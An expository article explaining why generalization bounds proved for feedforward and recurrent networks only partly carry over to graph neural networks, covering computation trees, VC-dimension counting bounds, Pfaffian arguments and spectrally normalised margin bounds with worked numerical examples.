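# Why generalization theory for feedforward and recurrent networks does not transfer directly to graph neural networks

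## How the three kinds of network compute, and what a generalization bound says

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes to fit a set of examples. A generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how much worse the trained network can do on new examples than on the training examples. Learning theorists proved such bounds for feedforward and recurrent networks before they had many results for graph neural networks. Feedforward networks pass an input of fixed length through a stack of layers. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time. Graph neural networks work on a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the members of a social network and their friendships.

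In a message-passing network, the leading graph neural network design, every node holds a vector and repeatedly updates it using its neighbours' vectors. Each update resembles a feedforward layer and, even more closely, a recurrent step, but only some parts of the proofs written for those older networks carry over to graphs. Identifying those parts requires some familiarity with how all three networks compute and what kind of result the proofs establish.

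### Three update rules

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, write a feedforward network as one nested formula, which unpacks into one line per layer:

$$h^{\ell} = \sigma_\ell\big(A_\ell\, h^{\ell-1}\big), \qquad h^0 = x, \qquad \ell = 1,\dots,L.$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, $L$ is the number of layers and $h^\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. Each layer has its own weight matrix $A_\ell$, and $\sigma_\ell$ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as the one that replaces every negative entry with zero. The last vector $h^L$ holds one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

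For a recurrent network the input is a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_L$. The plain version that Chen, Li and Zhao (2019), in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyse runs as follows:

$$h_\ell = \sigma_h\big(U h_{\ell-1} + W x_\ell\big), \qquad y_\ell = \sigma_y\big(V h_\ell\big), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

The hidden state $h_\ell$ is a vector that carries forward information from the items so far, and $y_\ell$ is the output after item $\ell$. The functions $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_y$ are nonlinearities. The weight matrices $U$, $W$ and $V$ have no index $\ell$ because the network uses the same three matrices at every step, however long the sequence is.

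The message-passing rule comes from Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*:

$$h_v^{\ell} = \phi\Big(W_1 x_v + W_2\,\rho\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)} g\big(h_u^{\ell-1}\big)\Big)\Big).$$

Here $v$ is a node, $x_v$ is its feature vector (for example, the type of an atom), and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The vector $h_v^\ell$, of width $r$, represents node $v$ after step $\ell$. The function $g$ transforms each neighbour's vector before the sum, $\rho$ transforms the sum, and $\phi$ is the final nonlinearity. The weight matrix $W_1$ acts on the node's own features, and the weight matrix $W_2$ acts on the input from its neighbours.

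This rule resembles the recurrent rule. $W_1$ multiplies the features, as $W$ did, and $W_2$ multiplies the result of the previous step, as $U$ did. Unlike the recurrent rule, it includes a sum and runs at all nodes at once.

### What changes on a graph

Garg and colleagues name three ways graph neural networks differ from feedforward and recurrent networks: the weights repeat across the width of the network as well as its depth, the neighbourhoods are irregular, and each node combines information from its neighbours without regard to their order.

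A recurrent network applies the same matrix $U$ at each step, whereas a graph network applies $W_2$ both at each step and at every node within a step. Changing one entry of $W_2$ therefore changes the contributions from all neighbours at once, and again at the next step. These changes are not guaranteed to cancel, so a proof that bounds how far the output moves when the weights move has to add them all up.

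This description fits only some graph networks, though. The graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling introduced in 2017, has a separate matrix for each layer. Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, give its rule as

$$H^{\ell+1} = \sigma\big(S H^{\ell} W_\ell\big), \qquad \ell = 0,\dots,L-1,$$

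where $H^\ell$ is a matrix with one row per node, $W_\ell$ is the weight matrix of the layer, and $S$ is the diffusion matrix, which spreads the node vectors over the graph. The general definition of message passing that Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, uses is similar on this point. All nodes share the aggregation function within a step, but it may differ from one step to the next. So sharing along the width is common to the whole family, while sharing along the depth belongs to the recurrent members of it. Leaving aside the final classifier, the network of Garg and colleagues has $2r^2$ weights however many steps it runs. A GCN of constant width $r$ has $Lr^2$. In this respect a GCN is closer to a feedforward network, and a proof about it can more easily start from feedforward theory.

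Graph networks must also handle neighbourhoods of different sizes. A feedforward weight matrix has a fixed number of columns and can only multiply an input of that width, whereas one node in a graph may have a single neighbour and another a thousand. Summing the neighbours' vectors removes the mismatch, because the sum of any number of vectors of width $r$ has width $r$. However, the sum can grow with the number of neighbours. If each neighbour contributes a vector of norm at most 1, the sum over $k$ neighbours can have norm $k$, which is how the maximum node degree $d$ enters bounds for graph networks.

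Normalisation helps with this. The usual GCN includes each node among its own neighbours and weights the edge between nodes of degree $d_i$ and $d_j$ by $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$. For degrees 3 and 1, the weight is $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2}$, or about 0.35.

The remaining difference is whether order matters. A recurrent network's output generally changes when its inputs are reordered, whereas a graph neural network aggregates a node's neighbors with a sum, mean or maximum, which is permutation-invariant. Earlier generalization theory treated this kind of symmetry globally, as a reordering of the whole input. On a graph it holds locally, at every node and in every step, and the reorderings at different nodes are independent. Garg and colleagues use this property by aggregating with a sum, and note that without invariance the proof would have to handle the orderings at each node separately. Considering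 only sums loses less generality than one might expect. Jegelka cites a theorem that any function of an unordered collection of bounded size, with elements from a countable set, can be computed by transforming each element, adding the results, and transforming the total.

### Unrolling a graph into trees

Writing out a recurrent network's computation step by step gives a chain, but doing the same for one node of a message-passing network gives a tree. Jegelka defines this computation tree recursively. The zero-step tree of node $v$ is a single vertex carrying the features $x_v$. The $\ell$-step tree has a root for $v$, with the $(\ell - 1)$-step tree of each neighbour $u$ attached beneath it.

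In a star graph with three leaves, a hub is joined to each of the leaves $a$, $b$ and $c$, and there are no other edges. Two steps of message passing on this graph unroll as follows.

| Level | Tree of the hub | Tree of leaf $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | hub | $a$ |
| 1 | $a$, $b$, $c$ | hub |
| 2 | hub, hub, hub | $a$, $b$, $c$ |
| Vertices in all | 7 | 5 |

The hub appears three more times at the bottom of its own tree, once under each leaf. Leaf $a$ also reappears at the bottom of its own tree, because the hub's neighbours include $a$. A vertex of the tree therefore has as many children as the corresponding node has neighbours, so the branching factor is at most the maximum degree $d$, as Garg and colleagues count it. Jegelka's survey gives $d-1$, which would apply if messages could not go back along the edge they came by, but the recipe above allows them to.

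A tree of this sort with three children at every vertex and a depth of 4 has $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$ vertices, while a recurrent network's chain of the same depth has 5. Jegelka describes a sequence as a tree with branching factor 1. For a branching factor $d > 1$ and $L$ steps, the tree has $(d^{L+1}-1)/(d-1)$ vertices, which grows exponentially in $L$, while the chain's $L+1$ vertices grow linearly.

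When the network runs, it computes each node's vector once per layer and all the neighbours use that result, so this growth does not occur. In a graph of four nodes, all joined to each other, each node has three neighbours and a four-step tree of 121 vertices, but running the network for four steps takes only 16 vector updates. The tree is a proof device that isolates everything that can influence one node's final vector and allows induction from the bottom level to the root. The 2020 bound of Garg and colleagues relies on this tree.

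Two nodes with identical trees get identical vectors whatever the weights, which limits what the network can compute. Ayday and colleagues give the example of a ring of ten nodes and a pair of separate rings of five. If all nodes start with the same features, every node in either graph has two neighbours that look like itself, so all the trees are identical and a GCN cannot tell the graphs apart. This matters for generalization as well as expressive power, because a class of models that cannot separate two graphs cannot give them different labels.

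### What a bound compares

Suppose there are $m$ training examples, each a pair of an input and its correct label. The standard theory assumes that all the pairs are drawn independently from one unknown probability distribution. The training error is the average error over these $m$ pairs. The expected error is the average error over the whole distribution, which is the error to expect on new data from the same source. The generalization gap is the expected error minus the training error.

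For a model fixed in advance, the gap is easy to control. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook result about averages of independent quantities, puts the two errors within about 4.3 percentage points of each other for $m = 1000$, with probability 95%. Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, explain why this does not settle the matter for a trained network. Training picked the model by looking at the very examples that now serve to test it, so the individual errors are no longer independent of one another. The usual escape is to prove something about every model that training could have picked, and to pay for the size of that collection:

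$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \text{complexity of the class} + \text{confidence term}.$$

The confidence term depends on $m$ and on the small probability $\delta$ with which the bound may fail. Nearly all the difficulty is in the complexity term. A bound on an error rate is called vacuous when its right-hand side is above 1, because it then guarantees nothing. The inequality covers every model in the class, including the worst one. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore call bounds of this form inherently pessimistic, since real training procedures do not tend to produce the worst model.

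The margin is one of three quantities that appear in almost every complexity term after 2017. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes. Scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a margin of 0.5 if the first class is correct and $-0.5$ if the second is. Margin bounds replace the plain error count on the training data with a stricter one. A wrong answer counts as 1, a right answer with margin above a chosen threshold $\gamma$ counts as 0, and a right answer with a smaller margin counts as a value in between, such as one half for a margin of $\gamma/2$. Raising $\gamma$ makes the count stricter but shrinks the complexity term in proportion to $1/\gamma$. Margins mean little on their own, because if a network's output is linear in its last weight matrix, doubling that matrix doubles all margins without changing any prediction.

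Something therefore has to measure the scale of the network, and this is the job of the spectral norm and the Lipschitz constant. The spectral norm of a matrix, $\|A\|_2$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 has spectral norm 3. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. Chen and colleagues illustrate the connection with a single layer $\sigma(Ax)$. If $\sigma$ has Lipschitz constant 1, then

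$$\|\sigma(Ax) - \sigma(Ax')\| \le \|A\|_2\,\|x - x'\| \quad\text{and}\quad \|\sigma(Ax) - \sigma(A'x)\| \le \|x\|\,\|A - A'\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The left inequality moves the input and keeps the weights. The right one moves the weights and keeps the input, which is the comparison a generalization proof needs, since it has to weigh one possible trained network against another on the same data. In a deep network both effects are at work, because a change to an early matrix alters the input of every later layer. The stretch factors then multiply: ten layers of spectral norm 2 can enlarge a change up to 1024 times. On a graph the sum adds a factor of its own. If three neighbours' vectors all shift by the same small amount in the same direction, their sum shifts by three times that amount, so the degree can multiply in at every step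 next to the spectral norm.

### Four measures of complexity

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. In Vasileiou and colleagues' version, a class of VC dimension $D$ contributes $\sqrt{2D\log(em/D)/m}$ to the bound for $m$ training examples. With $D = 100$ and $m = 10{,}000$, this is about 0.33. With $D = m$, it is $\sqrt 2$, so the bound is vacuous. Bartlett and colleagues consider this unavoidable for ordinary neural networks, which can often fit any labels on their training data. A measure that only counts labellings cannot distinguish such a class from the class of all functions.

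Rademacher complexity puts a softer question to the class: how well can it fit pure noise on the sample at hand? Attach a random sign $\epsilon_i = \pm 1$ to each training input, find the model $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$ whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average over all draws of the signs:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_{\epsilon}\Big[\sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \epsilon_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

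The measure is 0 for a class with a single model and 1 for a class of $\pm1$-valued models that can produce every pattern of signs. It also handles real-valued outputs, so it reflects the size of the weights and the margin, and it depends on the actual inputs rather than the worst possible ones. In the bounds of both Chen and colleagues and Garg and colleagues, the complexity term is twice this measure, computed for the models combined with the margin loss.

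A covering number is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that cover a set. Five intervals of radius 0.1 cover the stretch from 0 to 1. If distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, covering the unit cube in $p$ dimensions takes $5^p$ balls of the same radius, and the logarithm of that number grows only in proportion to $p$. For a class of models, a cover replaces infinitely many networks with a finite list such that every network behaves almost like one on the list. The second inequality above makes this possible, because a fine enough grid of weights gives a fine enough grid of outputs. A standard formula, Dudley's entropy integral, then converts covering numbers into an upper bound on Rademacher complexity. Another approach is to cover the inputs instead of the models. For graphs, this requires a way to measure the distance between two graphs, and the networks'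 outputs must change little when that distance is small.

PAC-Bayes bounds start from a probability distribution over weights, the prior $\pi$, fixed before anyone looks at the training data. After training there is a second distribution $Q$ around the learned weights, and the bound charges for the distance between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$:

$$\text{expected error of } Q \;\le\; \text{training error of } Q + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi) + \log(2m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

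If $\pi$ is a Gaussian of variance $s^2$ centred at zero, and $Q$ is the same Gaussian centred at the learned weights $w$, the divergence equals $\|w\|^2/(2s^2)$, so more noise gives a tighter bound. To extend the bound to the network without noise, the proof must show that, with probability above one half, noise of this size changes every output by less than a quarter of the margin threshold $\gamma$. How much noise a network tolerates depends on how far its outputs move when its weights change. PAC-Bayes arguments and covering arguments over models therefore need much the same estimate, and on graphs both must derive it for a rule that sums over neighbours.

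### Labelling graphs and labelling nodes

A generalization bound requires a clear definition of one training example, and graph tasks can define it in two quite different ways. In a graph-level task, each example is a whole graph with one label, such as a protein and its class. After the last step, a readout combines the node vectors into a single prediction. Garg and colleagues apply the same small classifier at every node, average the results, and predict label 1 if the average exceeds one half. The $m$ graphs are independent draws, as the standard theory requires. The parts of one graph may depend on each other in any way, just as Chen and colleagues allow the items within a sequence to depend on each other as long as the sequences are independent.

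A node-level task typically has one large graph with $n$ nodes, of which $m$ have known labels, and the aim is to predict the rest. An example is predicting the political affiliation of people in a social network from the known affiliations of a few. In this setting, called transductive, all the nodes, with their features and edges, are visible during training, and only some labels are missing. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that the generalization gap is awkward to define here because it is unclear over what distribution to take the expected error. Some analyses treat each node together with its graph as an independent draw. Others fix the graph and draw nodes from it independently, an assumption that the survey describes as neither widely accepted nor particularly intuitive. Transductive theory avoids this kind of expected error by comparing the error on the labelled nodes with the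 error on the remaining nodes of the same finite graph, so the only randomness is in which nodes received labels.

The star shows the problem with assuming independence. After two steps, the prediction for leaf $a$ depends on the features of $b$ and $c$, and the predictions for $b$ and $c$ depend on the features of $a$. Both *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (2026) and *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) give this dependence between nodes as the reason the standard analysis does not apply to node classification.

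## Counting bounds for sequences, trees and graphs, 1998 to 2018

Learning theorists first dealt with inputs of varying size through counting bounds, which limit a network's VC dimension in terms of its number of weights, $p$, and the size of its input. For a feedforward network, $p$ alone is enough. For a recurrent network, the bound also depends on input size because the same network accepts sequences of any length, just as one graph network accepts graphs of any size.

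### Recurrent networks and the length of the sequence

Koiran and Sontag (1998), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of recurrent neural networks*, derived several of their upper bounds by unfolding. A recurrent network that runs for $L$ steps computes the same function as a feedforward network with $L$ layers that share the same matrices, so VC theorems for feedforward networks apply. With a piecewise polynomial activation, such as the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, a network with $p$ adjustable weights takes on the order of $p$ arithmetic operations per step and $pL$ for the whole run. An earlier theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum bounds the VC dimension by the number of adjustable weights times the number of operations, which here gives order $p^2L$. For the logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, unfolding gives order $p^4L^2$.

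Weight sharing lowers the piecewise polynomial bound a little. With separate weights in every layer, there would be $pL$ weights and the bound would be $p^2L^2$. Koiran and Sontag proved that, for any sigmoid-shaped activation, there are recurrent networks with $p$ weights whose VC dimension is at least a constant times $pL$. The dependence on $L$ therefore remains for these networks, even though training adjusts only $p$ numbers however long the sequence is.

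In their proof, the binary digits of a weight store the labels. Suppose the hidden state starts at binary 0.101. At each step the network doubles it and removes the digit that moves in front of the point, so the removed digits are 1, then 0, then 1. An input sequence that is zero everywhere except at position $j$ makes the network output digit $j$. Three digits therefore label three sequences, and changing the starting number changes the labels. If the network stores several numbers, the value of the nonzero entry selects one of them.

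The full construction uses $14a+2$ weights to handle $a$ stored numbers, and each number supplies $L-2$ digits. A network with 142 weights can therefore label 1,000 sequences of length 102 in every possible way, and 2,000 sequences of length 202. The number of weights is the same in both cases, but the longer sequences give the network time to read more digits of each stored number.

This only works if the hidden state has unlimited precision. Threshold units, which output 0 or 1, cannot hold such a state, since $k$ of them have at most $2^k$ joint states. For threshold networks of a fixed size, Koiran and Sontag found that the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of $L$, and if the inputs are binary too, their bound does not depend on $L$. For sigmoid networks, the lower bound of order $pL$ is far below the upper bound of order $p^4L^2$, and Koiran and Sontag left open whether $L^2$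 could be replaced by $L$.

### Folding networks and the height of the tree

A folding network extends recurrence from chains to trees. It works upward from the leaves, applying the same small feedforward network at each vertex. This network takes the vertex's features and the codes of its children's subtrees, and returns a code for the subtree rooted at that vertex. A second network maps the root's code to the output. If every vertex has at most one child, this is an ordinary recurrent network.

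A folding network reuses its weights across both the width and depth of the tree, as a graph network does. However, the small network applied at each node has a fixed number of slots for subtrees, so it handles irregular branching by padding the empty slots with a standard code. Swapping two subtrees generally changes the result, so folding networks are not permutation invariant.

Hammer (2001), in *Generalization ability of folding networks*, bounded the VC dimension of these networks for various activations. These bounds are finite only if the size of the trees is limited. A chain is a tree, so the digit-reading construction shows that the VC dimension is infinite when tree height is unlimited. Hammer concluded that, in that case, no single bound on the generalization error can hold for every distribution of trees.

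Learning is still possible, because very tall trees are rare under any one distribution and the generalization gap therefore shrinks as the data grow. The number of examples needed depends on how quickly the probability of tall trees falls with height, and no fixed number is enough for all distributions.

Hammer proposed two ways to recover explicit bounds. The first assumes a limit on the probability of large trees in advance. For instance, if at most 1% of trees are taller than 10, those trees can add at most one percentage point to the expected error, and a finite bound for height 10 covers the rest. The second uses the height of the tallest tree in the training sample, which makes the bound depend on the data.

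Message passing with a fixed number of steps $L$ has no such problem with height, because every computation tree has height $L$. One could treat these trees as inputs to a folding network and reuse a bound for trees, but the trees can be large. In the earlier example of four fully connected nodes, a tree of 121 vertices would replace 16 vector updates, and a bound that grows with the square of this count would become about 57 times larger.

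### Graph networks and the number of nodes

In *The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of graph and recursive neural networks*, Scarselli, Tsoi and Hagenbuchner (2018) gave bounds that depend on the number of nodes in the graph. They studied the original graph neural network model of 2009, which repeats one shared update at all nodes until the node vectors stop changing. Garg and colleagues point out that a single designated node determines each graph's label in this setting. Vasileiou and colleagues note that this analysis, like some others, assumes each node is drawn independently together with its graph.

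For smooth activations, the proof relies on Pfaffian functions, whose derivatives are polynomials in the input, the function itself and a finite chain of similar functions. The logistic sigmoid $s$ is Pfaffian because $s' = s(1-s)$, and so are the hyperbolic tangent and the arctangent. Pfaffian functions are useful because, as with polynomials, a formula bounds the number of connected pieces in the solution set of a system of equations.

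Karpinski and Macintyre used this property in 1997 to bound the VC dimension of feedforward sigmoid networks, and the graph proof follows theirs. D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli (2024), in *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions*, wrote out the argument for newer networks. They give every coordinate of every node's vector its own variable and turn each update into an equation:

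$$h_v^{\ell+1} - \sigma\Big(W_{\ell}\, h_v^{\ell} + \sum_{u} a_{vu}\, W'_{\ell}\, h_u^{\ell} + b_\ell\Big) = 0.$$

The sum runs over all nodes $u$ of the graph. The input $a_{vu}$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, so only the neighbours of $v$ contribute to the sum.

Now fix a set of graphs and let the weights vary. Systems built from these equations cut the space of weights into pieces, and the number of pieces limits how many different labellings the network can produce. If $B$ is the largest possible number of connected pieces and $s$ is the number of equations, the VC dimension is at most

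$$2\log B + p\,(16 + 2\log s).$$

Nearly all of the bound comes from $B$. When $H$ units apply the sigmoid, the formula for $B$ contains the factor $2^{c(c-1)/2}$, with $c = pH$. Doubling the logarithm of this factor gives a leading term of $p^2H^2$.

Every step of this argument also holds for graphs. Shared weights count once in $p$, an irregular neighbourhood is another pattern of zeros and ones, and the order of the neighbours doesn't matter. Graph size enters mainly through $H$, because every node needs its own copy of the units.

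D'Inverno and colleagues also collected the upper bounds for each kind of network. The table below omits constant factors.

| Activation | Feedforward | Recurrent, $L$ items | Folding, $n$ tree vertices | Original graph networks, $n$ nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | $p\log p$ | $pL$ | $pn$ | $p\log n$ |
| Piecewise polynomial | $p^2$ | $p^2L$ | not listed | $p^2n\log n$ |
| Logistic sigmoid | $p^4$ | $p^4L^2$ | $p^4n^2$ | $p^4n^2$ |

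For the logistic sigmoid, the graph bound is the recurrent bound with the number of nodes in place of the sequence length. For piecewise polynomials, the graph bound has an extra factor of $\log n$. Scarselli and colleagues present this similarity as a main finding, and Vasileiou and colleagues call it unexpected because the graph architecture is much more complex. The similarity is good evidence that some of the older theory carries over, but it does not show that the two kinds of network have similar VC dimensions, because the graph bounds are only upper bounds.

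The polynomial row does not fit the pattern because its graph entry, $p\log n$, is far below its recurrent entry, $pL$. Koiran and Sontag proved that the recurrent bound is the best possible for nonlinear polynomials. The graph bound is probably lower because the original graph model has to settle into a stable state, which requires updates that shrink the differences between vectors. The constructions behind the recurrent lower bound enlarge these differences at every step.

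Scarselli and colleagues also write that the result suggests better generalization as the number of connected nodes increases. However, the VC bound increases with that number, and a larger bound gives a weaker guarantee.

### How many graphs the bound requires

To compare the sigmoid bound with their own, much tighter bound of 2020, Garg and colleagues expressed it in terms of the width $r$ of the node vectors. They take the VC dimension to scale as $r^6n^2$. This agrees with the leading term $p^2H^2$ for a network with about $r^2$ weights and $r$ units at each of $n$ nodes. The generalization gap is then of order

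$$\frac{r^3 n}{\sqrt m}.$$

With $r = 64$ and $n = 30$, the numerator is about 7.9 million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound drops below 1 only when the number of training graphs $m$ exceeds about $6\times10^{13}$.

For comparison, NCI1, a benchmark of molecules screened for activity against lung cancer, has 4,110 graphs with about 30 nodes each. At that size the expression comes to about 123,000, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The expression would be 0.47 for a network of width 1 and 3.7 for width 2.

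A recurrent network of the same width, reading sequences of 30 items, has about as many weights and units and would need about as many examples, so graphs are not what makes the bound loose. The counting argument extended from sequences to graphs almost unchanged, but it was already far too loose for sequences.

### Newer architectures and later counts

The networks that D'Inverno and colleagues analysed in 2024 are closer to current practice. Each layer has its own weight matrices, and a readout sums the final vectors of all nodes to label the whole graph. The leading term of their bound is of order $p^2L^2n^2r^2$, where $p$ is the number of weights, $L$ the number of layers, $n$ the number of nodes and $r$ the width. They also state how the bound grows with each quantity when the others stay fixed: as $n^2$, $L^4$, $r^6$ and $q^2$, where $q$ is the number of input features per node. In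 terms of the number of weights alone, it is of order $p^4$.

The powers of $L$ and $r$ are high because $p$ grows in proportion to $Lr^2$. The theorem, however, assumes that each function's parameter count is proportional to $r$, which would give only $r^4$. The sixth power fits the $r \times r$ matrices of the concrete network that D'Inverno and colleagues treat next.

The bound for that network has explicit constants. With three layers, width 64, 64 input features and graphs of 30 nodes, the network has $p = 24{,}833$ weights and $H = 5{,}761$ sigmoid units, so the leading term $p^2H^2$ is about $2\times10^{16}$.

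D'Inverno and colleagues reduce this somewhat by counting colours instead of nodes. The Weisfeiler–Leman (1-WL) test colours each node by its features, then repeatedly recolours it according to its own colour and those of its neighbours. Nodes with the same final colour have the same computation tree and hence the same vector, so D'Inverno and colleagues merge them into one node, record how many it stands for, and apply the Pfaffian argument to the smaller graph. The bound then grows with the square of the number of colours.

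Counting colours instead of nodes lowers the bound little on NCI1. Even the quarter of the molecules with the most repetition has 16,348 colours for 32,673 nodes, which halves the count and divides the bound by about four. The quarter with the least repetition has 26,243 colours for 27,667 nodes.

The same work includes experiments on NCI1 and two smaller datasets, using networks with widths from 8 to 128 and two to six layers. D'Inverno and colleagues report that the gap between training and test accuracy changed with width and depth in a way consistent with the bounds. This is weak support, since almost any bound that grows with network size would also be consistent with these results. D'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that they have no lower bounds and no precise formula linking the VC dimension to the gap they measured.

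One observation seems to conflict with the $n^2$ in the bound. The gap widened faster with width on PTC-MR, whose graphs average 14 nodes, than on PROTEINS, whose graphs average 39. D'Inverno and colleagues suggest that larger graphs may make overfitting less likely. But PTC-MR also has fewer graphs (344 versus 1,113), which alone could explain the difference.

Bounds for smooth activations are much larger than those for piecewise polynomial ones, and D'Inverno and colleagues think the gap probably reflects the current limits of the mathematics. Morris and colleagues had already proved a far smaller bound for piecewise polynomial activations in 2023. Vasileiou and colleagues' version, for piecewise linear activations, is of order $Lp\log(pu)$, where $u$ is the largest number of colours in a graph. For the three-layer network above, with $u = 30$ and constants ignored, this is roughly a million.

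Morris and colleagues also showed that when graph size is unlimited, the number of bits in the weights governs the VC dimension, and Daniëls and Geerts refined this result in 2024. The digit-reading construction likewise depends on the precision of the weights. If each of the 24,833 weights has 32 bits, there are at most $2^{794{,}656}$ different networks, so they cannot label more than 794,656 graphs in every possible way, however large the graphs are. For a network on an ordinary computer, this simple count gives a bound more than ten billion times smaller than the Pfaffian bound, but still about 190 times the number of graphs in NCI1.

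Other VC results from 2023 do not depend on the number of weights. Morris and colleagues showed that, for graphs of limited size with binary features, the VC dimension equals the number of graphs that the 1-WL test can separate. Franks and colleagues bounded the VC dimension by the square of a ratio, the radius of a ball containing the graphs' vectors divided by the margin between the two classes.

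## Norm-based bounds for feedforward and recurrent networks, 2017 to 2019

A ratio of radius to margin depends on a model's scale, not its number of weights. In 2017, two groups of learning theorists used quantities of this kind to bound the generalization error of deep feedforward networks. A matrix with a million entries may stretch vectors very little, and a network made of such matrices changes its output only slightly when its weights change slightly. Researchers later extended these norm-based bounds to graphs. Each original proof has a step that works for a stack of layers, a chain or a regular grid but fails, or gives a looser bound, on a graph.

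### Covering a feedforward network layer by layer

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers all feedforward networks of a given shape and all margin thresholds $\gamma$ at once. Suppose that every input has norm at most $B$, that no layer is wider than $r$, and that each nonlinearity has Lipschitz constant 1 and maps zero to zero. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \text{margin error on the training data} + \tilde O\left(\frac{B\,R\,\ln r}{\gamma\sqrt m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right),$$

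$$R = \Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|A_\ell\|_2\Big)\left(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{\|A_\ell^\top-M_\ell^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_\ell\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithms. The first factor of $R$ is the product of the spectral norms, and the second adds up one contribution per layer. The matrix $M_\ell$ is a reference fixed in advance, and $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the rows of $A_\ell - M_\ell$, one row for each unit in the layer. Bartlett and colleagues use zero as the reference for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They suggest the identity matrix for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input.

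In a ten-layer network of width 64 whose weight matrices only rotate vectors, every matrix row has length 1. If the reference matrices are zero, then $R = 10^{3/2}\cdot 64$, or about 2,024. When $B = \gamma$, the main term of the bound, without constants and logarithms, drops below 1 at about 4.1 million training examples.

Doubling all ten matrices multiplies $R$ by 1,024. If the nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the doubling also multiplies every output and margin by 1,024, so $R/\gamma$ stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses this kind of rescaling to show that a margin bound without the norms would not be valid.

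The proof builds a cover of the class of networks one layer at a time. For a single layer, Maurey's sparsification lemma approximates the product of the matrix and the data by an average of a few simple pieces. The number of pieces depends on the norms and on the accuracy required, and the number of entries in the matrix enters only through a logarithm. Now let $X_\ell$ hold the outputs of layer $\ell$ for all training examples, and let $\hat X_\ell$ be the matching member of the cover. Then

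$$\|X_\ell-\hat X_\ell\| \;\le\; \|A_\ell\|_2\,\|X_{\ell-1}-\hat X_{\ell-1}\| + \varepsilon_\ell,$$

where $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the error that the approximation of layer $\ell$ adds. With spectral norm 2 and the same error $\varepsilon$ in every layer, the total is $\varepsilon$ after one layer, $3\varepsilon$ after two, $7\varepsilon$ after three and $1{,}023\,\varepsilon$ after ten. Early layers therefore need finer covers. The exponents $2/3$ and $3/2$ in $R$ come from dividing the total error among the layers at the lowest cost. Multiplying the sizes of the layers' covers gives the size of a cover for the whole network, and Dudley's integral does the rest.

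This induction assumes that each layer applies only a weight matrix and a fixed nonlinearity, so a single number limits how much the layer can stretch any input. A graph network also sums over neighbours, and how much that sum can stretch the node vectors depends on the input graph. On a star with 9 leaves, it can multiply their combined norm by 3, and on a star with 100 leaves by 10. The induction also uses a separate matrix and cover for each layer, so if a network reuses one matrix in all $L$ layers, the induction would count it $L$ times.

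Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the Rademacher complexity of a class of ReLU networks constrained only by the product of spectral norms is at least proportional to that product. Any upper bound on the complexity of this class must therefore grow at least in proportion to the product, but the result does not show that the second factor of $R$ is necessary.

They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms was larger for random labels, as was the gap between test and training error. The product kept growing late in training, after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The normalised margins also ranked datasets sensibly by difficulty. Handwritten digits were easier than CIFAR-10, while CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, was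 about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. These experiments used the bound to compare training runs, not to guarantee an error rate.

### Adding noise to the weights

A few weeks later, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) gave a shorter proof of a similar bound in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. They start from the PAC-Bayes inequality, so they mainly need to determine how much noise can be added to a ReLU network's weights before any output changes by $\gamma/4$.

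Add a noise matrix $E_\ell$ to each $A_\ell$, with $\|E_\ell\|_2 \le \|A_\ell\|_2/L$, and let $\Delta_\ell$ be the resulting change in the output of layer $\ell$. This change has two sources. The layer passes on the change from the layer below, and its own noise acts on a vector of norm at most $B\prod_{j<\ell}\|A_j\|_2$:

$$\Delta_\ell \;\le\; \Big(1+\frac1L\Big)\|A_\ell\|_2\,\Delta_{\ell-1} + \|E_\ell\|_2\,B\prod_{j<\ell}\|A_j\|_2 .$$

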